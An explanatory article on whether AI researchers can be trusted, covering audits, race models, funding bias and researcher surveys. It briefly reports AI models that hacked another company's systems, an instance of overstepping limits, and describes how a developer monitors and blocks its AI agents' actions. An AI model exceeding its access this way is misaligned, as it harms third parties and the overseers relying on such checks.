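# Can scientists be trusted to develop AI responsibly? Motives, incentives and the safeguards on AI research

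## What is being asked, and which safeguards exist

The responsible development of artificial intelligence (AI) is a subject in research ethics and technology policy. It concerns whether the public can rely on the people who build AI systems to foresee harm and hold back when they should. It also concerns which rules bind them when good intentions are not enough. Doctors, biologists and nuclear physicists had similar debates earlier, and each field ended up with its own mix of customs, committees and laws. Much AI work is dual-use research, which has a good purpose but produces results that could also cause serious harm. For example, a model that helps engineers find and fix security flaws in their software can also help intruders find them.

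### Three questions in one

Whether scientists can be trusted to develop AI responsibly depends on whether they mean well, whether they judge risk accurately, and whether their institutions let them act on that judgement. A sincere researcher may still misread the evidence, and one who reads it correctly may work for a company whose leaders feel unable to stop development.

Evidence on motive consists mostly of what researchers have said, signed or given up. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), 1,386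 employees of such companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatures are decent evidence that concern is common inside the companies, but they don't show what employees who did not sign think.

Judgement is easier to check, because somebody else can go over the same evidence. METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, did this for two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. This is a third-party audit, in which a body that the developer does not control checks the developer's conduct or claims. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a survey of model use with a small sample and coarse questions, and its argument overlooked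 the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR judged the August report more favourably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Companies set capability thresholds like this one to mark levels of dangerous ability at which a model triggers stricter safeguards.

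Outsiders also misjudge how much AI speeds up AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's work substantially, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate in November was about two times. Some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the frontier developer OpenAI, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he does not know which abilities will appear at the next stage of training progress, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

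Employers can also act as a safeguard, and companies do sometimes stop. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and the company prepared to sell shares to the public. This is not necessarily hypocrisy, because METR's comparison starts in October 2025 and Amodei published his call on 12 September 2026, so most of the speed-up came first. But it suggests that even a chief executive who wants the whole field to slow down may not slow his own company alone.

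### Character or competition

People who would rely on researchers point first to their knowledge. Most frontier research happens inside companies, and the people who train a model are the most likely to notice when it behaves oddly. They also have a personal stake, since an accident on the scale they fear would harm them too. They have shown some willingness to share information that could help competitors. OpenAI published its internal measurements of training progress, although Pachocki concedes that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. People inside a field can also write rules quickly. These are the arguments for self-regulation, in which a profession or industry writes and enforces its own rules without legal penalties. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that every major academic publisher introduced rules on disclosing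 the use of AI within months of ChatGPT's release, and that defenders of self-regulation treat this speed as proof that scientists can adapt. The same paper finds that putting those rules into practice has stalled. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia defended self-regulation, arguing that AI companies would pace themselves safely.

The opposing view rests on structural incentives, meaning pressures from pay, funding, competition or career rules that act on researchers whatever their personal motives. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes how these pressures work in the market. Responsible practice costs money at the start and can slow a product down. The market does not reward it, because customers do not know about it and investors cannot tell which firms have done it, and regulation usually arrives after the damage. A researcher who objects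 can resign, but the company can hire another. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would simply change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same pressures act on the rules a company writes for itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he expects that if a model technically crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold. If this is right, researchers with better motives would make the work more pleasant and perhaps more careful, but somebody would still build the same systems at about the same time.

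The two views differ on whether restraint by one person or company changes what gets built. That depends a good deal on how many others could do the same work. This disagreement affects the choice of remedy less than one might expect, because some people who distrust regulation still want an outside check. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, said in the same weeks that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

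### Who the researchers are

University staff typically work on grants, publish their results and answer to their institution's committees when they study people. Few have the computing power to train a frontier model. Company staff train these models, usually under confidentiality agreements, and often own shares in the employer whose products they are meant to judge. Many people move between the two, so the groups differ more in who pays them and who may see their results than in the kind of people they are.

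AI systems now do part of the research themselves. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

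The method calls for some caution because Anthropic assessed its own work using its own model. IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Mint describes the index as a prototype. The share of work that AI does is also not a measure of its share of the progress. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that METR concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

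In the passages of METR's own inquiry that Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, mainly because it helps human researchers and less because of work it does alone. Pachocki writes that AI has also made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models.

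*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), a small study of people using AI tools for early-stage research, found that nine of fifteen participants thought AI cannot bear responsibility for core scholarly judgement. If they are right, the staff who delegate work to AI must answer for it, though they can look at very little of it. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screens every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for additional automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

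Anthropic also disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing power for research driven by AI. Reuters noted in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company calls these figures conservative, because when computing served safety and capability equally, it was counted as capability work. Safety research also needs less computing than model training, so the percentages are a poor measure of effort.

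### Safeguards by stage

The oldest safeguards are at universities. An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, must approve research on human participants before it starts. The board protects the people in the study, so a team that trains a model without recruiting anyone may never face IRB review. An institutional biosafety committee reviews experiments with genetically modified or hazardous organisms. At AI conferences, peer reviewers can attach an ethics flag to a submitted paper that they think raises an ethical concern.

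Frontier developers have built their own safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, compares models with PhD-level experts on chemistry and biology protocols and tests for early signs that a model could copy itself across computers or speed up AI research, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

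| Stage | Safeguard | Who runs it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a project starts | Institutional review board | University, hospital or other research institution | Yes in many countries; in the US mainly for federally funded research and medical trials |
| Before a project starts | Institutional biosafety committee | Research institution | In the US mostly a condition of federal funding; statute in some other countries |
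| During the work | Frontier safety framework with capability thresholds | Frontier developer | Partial: the company sets the content, but California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it |
| During the work | Monitoring of AI agents | Frontier developer | Generally none |
| During the work | Third-party audit | Outside body such as METR | Usually none; the developer grants access by agreement |
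| Before publication | Ethics flag | Conference reviewers and organisers | None, though organisers can reject a paper |
| Before release | Safety case | Frontier developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Usually none of its own; a safety framework may call for one |
| Before release | Government testing | Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute | In the UK, voluntary |
| After an incident | Report to a public authority | Frontier developer | Yes for the largest developers in the EU and California |
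| After an incident | Outside investigation | Independent researchers | Usually none; it depends on access |

The law is strongest where the hazard is to a patient or comes from a microbe, and after something has gone wrong. While companies train and test their models, most checks need the developer's consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the benefits and limits of relying on that consent. The assessors saw internal data that no outsider normally sees. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR kept the right to disclose this removal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

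Access is a bigger problem here than money. METR's funds come mainly from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and METR states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. An evaluator with this arrangement can report its findings honestly and still depend on the company for access to the models.

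Each kind of evidence on researchers' conduct has its own weaknesses, so a claim is more credible when two kinds with different weaknesses support it. Researchers can use a formal model to predict how a race would affect cautious companies, but the prediction holds only under the model's assumptions about those companies. People who answer surveys may describe themselves too favourably, and committee records cover only the projects that came before a committee. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies for information about automated AI research.

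## Competition and money: models, experiments and funding records

Developers who want to avoid harm can still cause it in two ways. Competition can put cautious developers at such a disadvantage that each takes risks it would rather avoid. Several developers may also decide separately whether a project is safe, in which case the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Researchers have built formal models of both.

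### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

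A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team would have a high e if it felt malice towards its rivals, but also if it distrusted their values or expected them to misuse the technology.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With n teams the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), which here is 2/5, or 0.4. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01 from that level, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth e × s, or 0.4, so the team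 gains 0.002. But it would have won a fifth of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.002 that cancels the gain. At any higher safety level the gain from a cut would exceed the loss, so the teams keep cutting until they reach 0.4.

The probability of disaster is then 60%, although no team prefers a disaster to any other outcome. Each team's expected payoff is also lower, at 0.08 in equilibrium compared with 0.2 if all five had kept to complete safety.

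The paper's formulas give the probability of disaster in other cases too. The table keeps µ at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, information about capability can too, because a team that knows it is weak has good reason to gamble, whereas one that doesn't know where it stands has to weigh the average case. When every team can see every other team's capability, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. With enmity at 1, a team that is only 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

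There are exceptions. When µ = 4, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

Most of this depends on the assumption that safety only slows a team down. The teams also choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does afterwards. Later work has challenged both assumptions.

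### When everybody means well

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled agents who do not compete. All of them care only about the common good, and each can go ahead with a project without the others' consent. Each estimates the project's value with some random error. If the project is harmful and each agent has probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

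Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten labs, that chance rises to 65%. Better motives would not change these numbers, since the model already assumes perfect ones. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits there but had not.

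AI companies are likely to share some mistakes because they hire from the same pool, read the same papers and use similar tests. The next table shows how shared mistakes change the chance that a dangerous project goes ahead. In the middle row, one flaw has a 5% chance of misleading all five labs at once, and separate mistakes bring each lab's total chance of error to 10%.

| How the five labs' errors are related | Any lab can go ahead alone | Three of the five must agree |
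|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half shared | 28% | 5% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, because five labs that make the same mistake pose no more risk than one. They also make voting much less useful, because a majority vote among labs that all trust the same faulty test gives no more protection than a single lab's decision.

Requiring all five labs to agree would make a dangerous project very unlikely if their errors were independent, but it would also let a single lab block a good project. If each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly judging such a project dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a veto in the United Nations Security Council.

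A lab can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would mean if it were the only one in favour. In the paper's example, the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. A lab that alone can act should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two labs the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as affecting all agents, when those who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. This seems right in theory, but it requires a lab to estimate how many others could act and how independent their judgement is, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

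They also point out that it matters who votes. A vote among those able to carry out a project excludes people who could have gained that ability but didn't because they thought the project a bad idea. This is a serious problem for AI. People who thought frontier models too dangerous to build mostly didn't found companies to build them, so a vote among frontier developers would exclude many of the most cautious people.

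Another reply is that if people had always deferred to the group, the world might well have been worse off, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so they benefited from a push towards independent action. Science now rewards originality and being first, so there may be little excess deference left to correct. The historical argument is also weaker where a mistake could be irreversible, because there are few past mistakes of that kind to learn from.

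### Sales, liability and newer race models

Some safety work helps a company compete. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* argued against the 2013 model, saying that development teams would have to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world. A coding agent that deletes its customers' files will not sell well. Reputation has a similar effect when buyers can see a failure and trace it to the company. But these pressures mainly reward safety that customers notice, while a precaution against a rare catastrophe adds cost and may never make a visible difference.

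*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In the model, well-designed private liability deters the racers, but raising the damage from a catastrophe does not. Greater damage widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which they deploy a system even though its expected value, allowing for risk, is negative. According to the paper, liability can work even though nobody would be left to sue after an existential disaster, because lesser accidents and existential ones come from the same underlying failure, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company that does not know how bad such a failure would be has to allow for the lesser accidents, for which it would have to pay, and its precautions against those also reduce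 the existential risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, more than its supporters think, and that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If so, cooperation serves every party's interests better and, in the terms of the 2013 model, the competitors have misjudged their payoffs. That may be true, but it would only stop the race if the competitors came to believe it.

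*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models AI development as a race, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. Restricting computing power doesn't always help in this model. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

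Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. They start from a remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. If another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 3% but carry a 2% risk of ending all profits forever, the firm continues. Once the monthly risk reaches 4%, it would rather stop, provided its rival also stops.

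If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other to be rational, the race ends at or before this point. A firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, they can race until disaster is certain. The same happens, however good the monitoring, when each firm trusts too little that its rival is rational. At middling levels of trust, partial improvements in monitoring can make things worse, because a firm may then wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

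The two results are compatible because they concern different information. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, which is the only response the 2013 model allows, while a firm that knows a rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. On this reading, an inspector who could confirm a pause without revealing each company's progress would provide the more useful information.

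*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition between labs adds to the risk of catastrophe during a "takeoff period". This period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs would get through it in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would extend the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, would lower it only to 53.6%.

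These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set how strongly the labs respond to the prize so that the model would reproduce that speed. The benefit of delay also comes largely from the assumption that safety knowledge builds up steadily with time. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Without this buildup, slowing down would mostly prolong the exposure to dangerous systems.

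Gan attributes the excess speed to the contest for the prize and to each of three labs counting only about a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest accounts for about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

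These models also suggest that restraint by one company does some good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone. Neither result gives much reason to expect a company to keep up its restraint alone, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

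### People in a simulated race

Very few experiments have tested how people behave in such a race. Economists who study contests find that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything, but their experiments rarely include repeated choices in which taking more risk also increases speed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested such choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the study.

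The participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

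Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The scoring may explain some of this. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round in nine wins the whole prize instead of half. That round adds a 10% risk of a setback in the 90% group and just under 7% in the 60% group, so the incentive to play Unsafe once was strong in both.

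The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Based on the regression estimates, players in that group seem to have chosen Unsafe more often, but the caption to the main figure gives the opposite result.

In an analysis that the researchers had not planned, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe in the previous round as after a rival chose Safe. This looks like the gradual erosion of safety that Armstrong and colleagues described, but in the statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and just short of the usual threshold for significance.

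The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, being ahead made a player less likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was barely significant and depended on whether the analysis included the player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect of being ahead was in the opposite direction.

The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. One participant's Unsafe choice did not endanger anyone else, whereas the formal models are about shared disasters. The participants were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, playing for small sums. At most, the study modestly supports the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking even when they are not especially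 inclined to take risks.

### Sponsors and published results

Structural incentives also affect research through funding. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Their share of papers is smaller. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had an author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. Neither count shows whether company money changes what researchers report, and AI research has few of the repeated, standardised studies with different sponsors that could test this directly.

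Medicine has many comparisons of trial results by funding source. The most careful is *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), which used the fact that different sponsors often test the same pair of psychiatric drugs against each other. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor and funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of those trials, and in one of three trials with other funding. All the trials were randomised, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which drug.

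Across the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. It was also 73% more likely to be the most effective drug in its trial.

Most of the effect Oostrom found arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published. She found no sign that sponsors had tilted the trials through the choice of patients, the dose or the length of treatment. The published record would therefore mislead even if every scientist ran an honest trial. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before starting them, though other rules and habits changed in the same years. An equivalent for AI would have companies list their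 safety tests before running them, so that outsiders could notice when a result was missing.

The wider literature mostly agrees. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. It found more favourable results and conclusions when the manufacturer paid for the research, and the usual checks of a trial's quality did not explain the difference. The conclusions of industry-funded studies were also less likely to match their results.

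An older comparison of psychiatric studies, *Relationship between drug company funding and outcomes of clinical psychiatric research*, found favourable outcomes in 78% of studies sponsored by the drug's manufacturer, 48% of those without industry money and 28% of those sponsored by a competitor. The competitor figure suggests that the direction of the result depends on whose drug is being tested. But such simple comparisons probably overstate the effect of money. Oostrom found that companies also choose to test their more effective drugs, and to test them against weaker alternatives.

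The pattern persists in recent, highly cited clinical trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding.

Animal research is an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in those without industry funding. A plausible reason is that a company at this stage is deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials, so a false positive would cost it a great deal. AI companies have a similar interest in accurate tests when they decide how to develop their own models. If they resemble drug companies in this respect, the tests they run for their own use deserve more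 trust than the results they choose to publish.

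## What researchers and the public say in surveys and interviews

In the race models, nobody wants a disaster. One way to check this assumption is to ask researchers what worries them and who should be held responsible for the harm AI causes. Their answers are mostly reassuring about motives, but they come from small, self-selected groups, and it is much harder to tell whether people act on what they say.

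### A large survey with few replies

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June 2024, the team from University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers since 2020. They analysed 4,260 replies.

Of those who replied, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Only 9% of respondents thought the risks were greater. The UCL team was surprised that two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems "should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world impacts. A majority also said the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities.

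The reported response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the analysed replies amount to 4.3%. At rates this low, the results depend heavily on who chooses to reply. If only half of the people invited thought creators should be held responsible, but they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, two thirds of the replies would agree, as in the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people with an interest in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

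The sample is also mostly academic, with 77% of respondents working in universities or research organisations. That leaves about 980 people in industry and government, and only some of them could have worked for frontier developers. It also included social scientists who study AI and researchers who apply it in other sciences. The survey is therefore a better guide to opinion in universities than to opinion among the people who train frontier models. Company researchers were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI's risks, but similar shares in every sector thought computer scientists were the best people to judge those risks.

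### What worries researchers most

Only 3.4% of the survey's respondents named existential risk, such as human extinction, as the one thing that most worried them about AI. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence, and they present the result as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in media and policy.

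People can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. This is a fair criticism of using the answers as forecasts, but the answers still suggest that many researchers take the possibility seriously.

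The UCL team also put some closely related answers into separate groups. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, unspecified fears about safety for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. With existential risk added, these total up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one group. But malicious use and misuse together would come to about 20%, so the team is right that most researchers worry first about what people will do with AI.

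In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. They were more likely than the rest to worry about existential risk or alignment, and much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Those who worry and those who want speed may be different people, but one person can also hold both views, because someone who expects the technology to arrive whatever they do has less reason to hold back.

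### Who should be in charge

Agreeing that creators should be held responsible commits respondents to little, because the statement doesn't specify whether the creators are researchers or their employers, or whether they should pay damages or just accept blame. Researchers' other answers suggest that many of them see the danger mainly in how people use AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers about their greatest worry concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Only 3.2% concerned development for profit, and 2.1% the conduct of large technology companies. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that the public would have a say in how society uses AI but little say in what researchers build.

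Many researchers distrust the companies that now do most frontier AI work. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 US experts. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Company staff may be more confident because they chose firms they already trusted, grew loyal to them, or know more about the precautions their employers take. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences and did not weight their answers, so the percentages describe only those who replied.

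The experts in this survey had little more faith in government. More than half (56%) were more concerned that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much, but 53% were not confident that it would regulate effectively.

They may prefer some third body. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. It was carried out in 2019, before ChatGPT and the present race, and its response rate was 17%, higher than UCL's but still low. The researchers rated how far they trusted organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Only scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and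 Microsoft scored higher than other technology companies. Researchers working in the US gave the US military 0.73.

Zhang and colleagues note that the scientific bodies researchers trusted most had only a small role in developing or managing AI. Their role has not changed much since. It may be easier to trust an organisation that has never had to make an unpopular decision about AI.

Many researchers already supported restraint in 2019, when 68% of those surveyed wanted AI safety to have a higher priority and 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm. Their support for openness depended on what would be shared. While 84% said that scientists must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model.

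### What researchers think of their colleagues

Surveys record how many people agree with a statement, but not how they think about it. Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed fifteen AI and biotechnology researchers about catastrophic risk for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. More than a third were at the top of their field, and most worked in the US. Nathan and Hyams found them through their own contacts and people those contacts recommended. They wanted a varied group that could explain its reasoning, and did not claim it represented scientists in general.

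Many of the interviewees had what Nathan and Hyams call an "engineering mindset". They valued understanding and building things for their own sake, which left them less interested in rules. A senior AI researcher said he would rather not have to think about policy at all, because he found it "boring and distressing". Another described himself as curious about the nature of thinking and not much concerned with applications. Both treated an interest in governance as a personal preference that a scientist could reasonably lack, though neither denied that governance matters.

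Most interviewees nonetheless had detailed opinions about governance, from publication rules to the screening of DNA orders. Many believed this made them unusual. One said computer scientists know somebody will have to create laws and institutions to control AI, but think it is "somebody else's job". Another thought most people working to make AI more capable would oppose any governance of their research.

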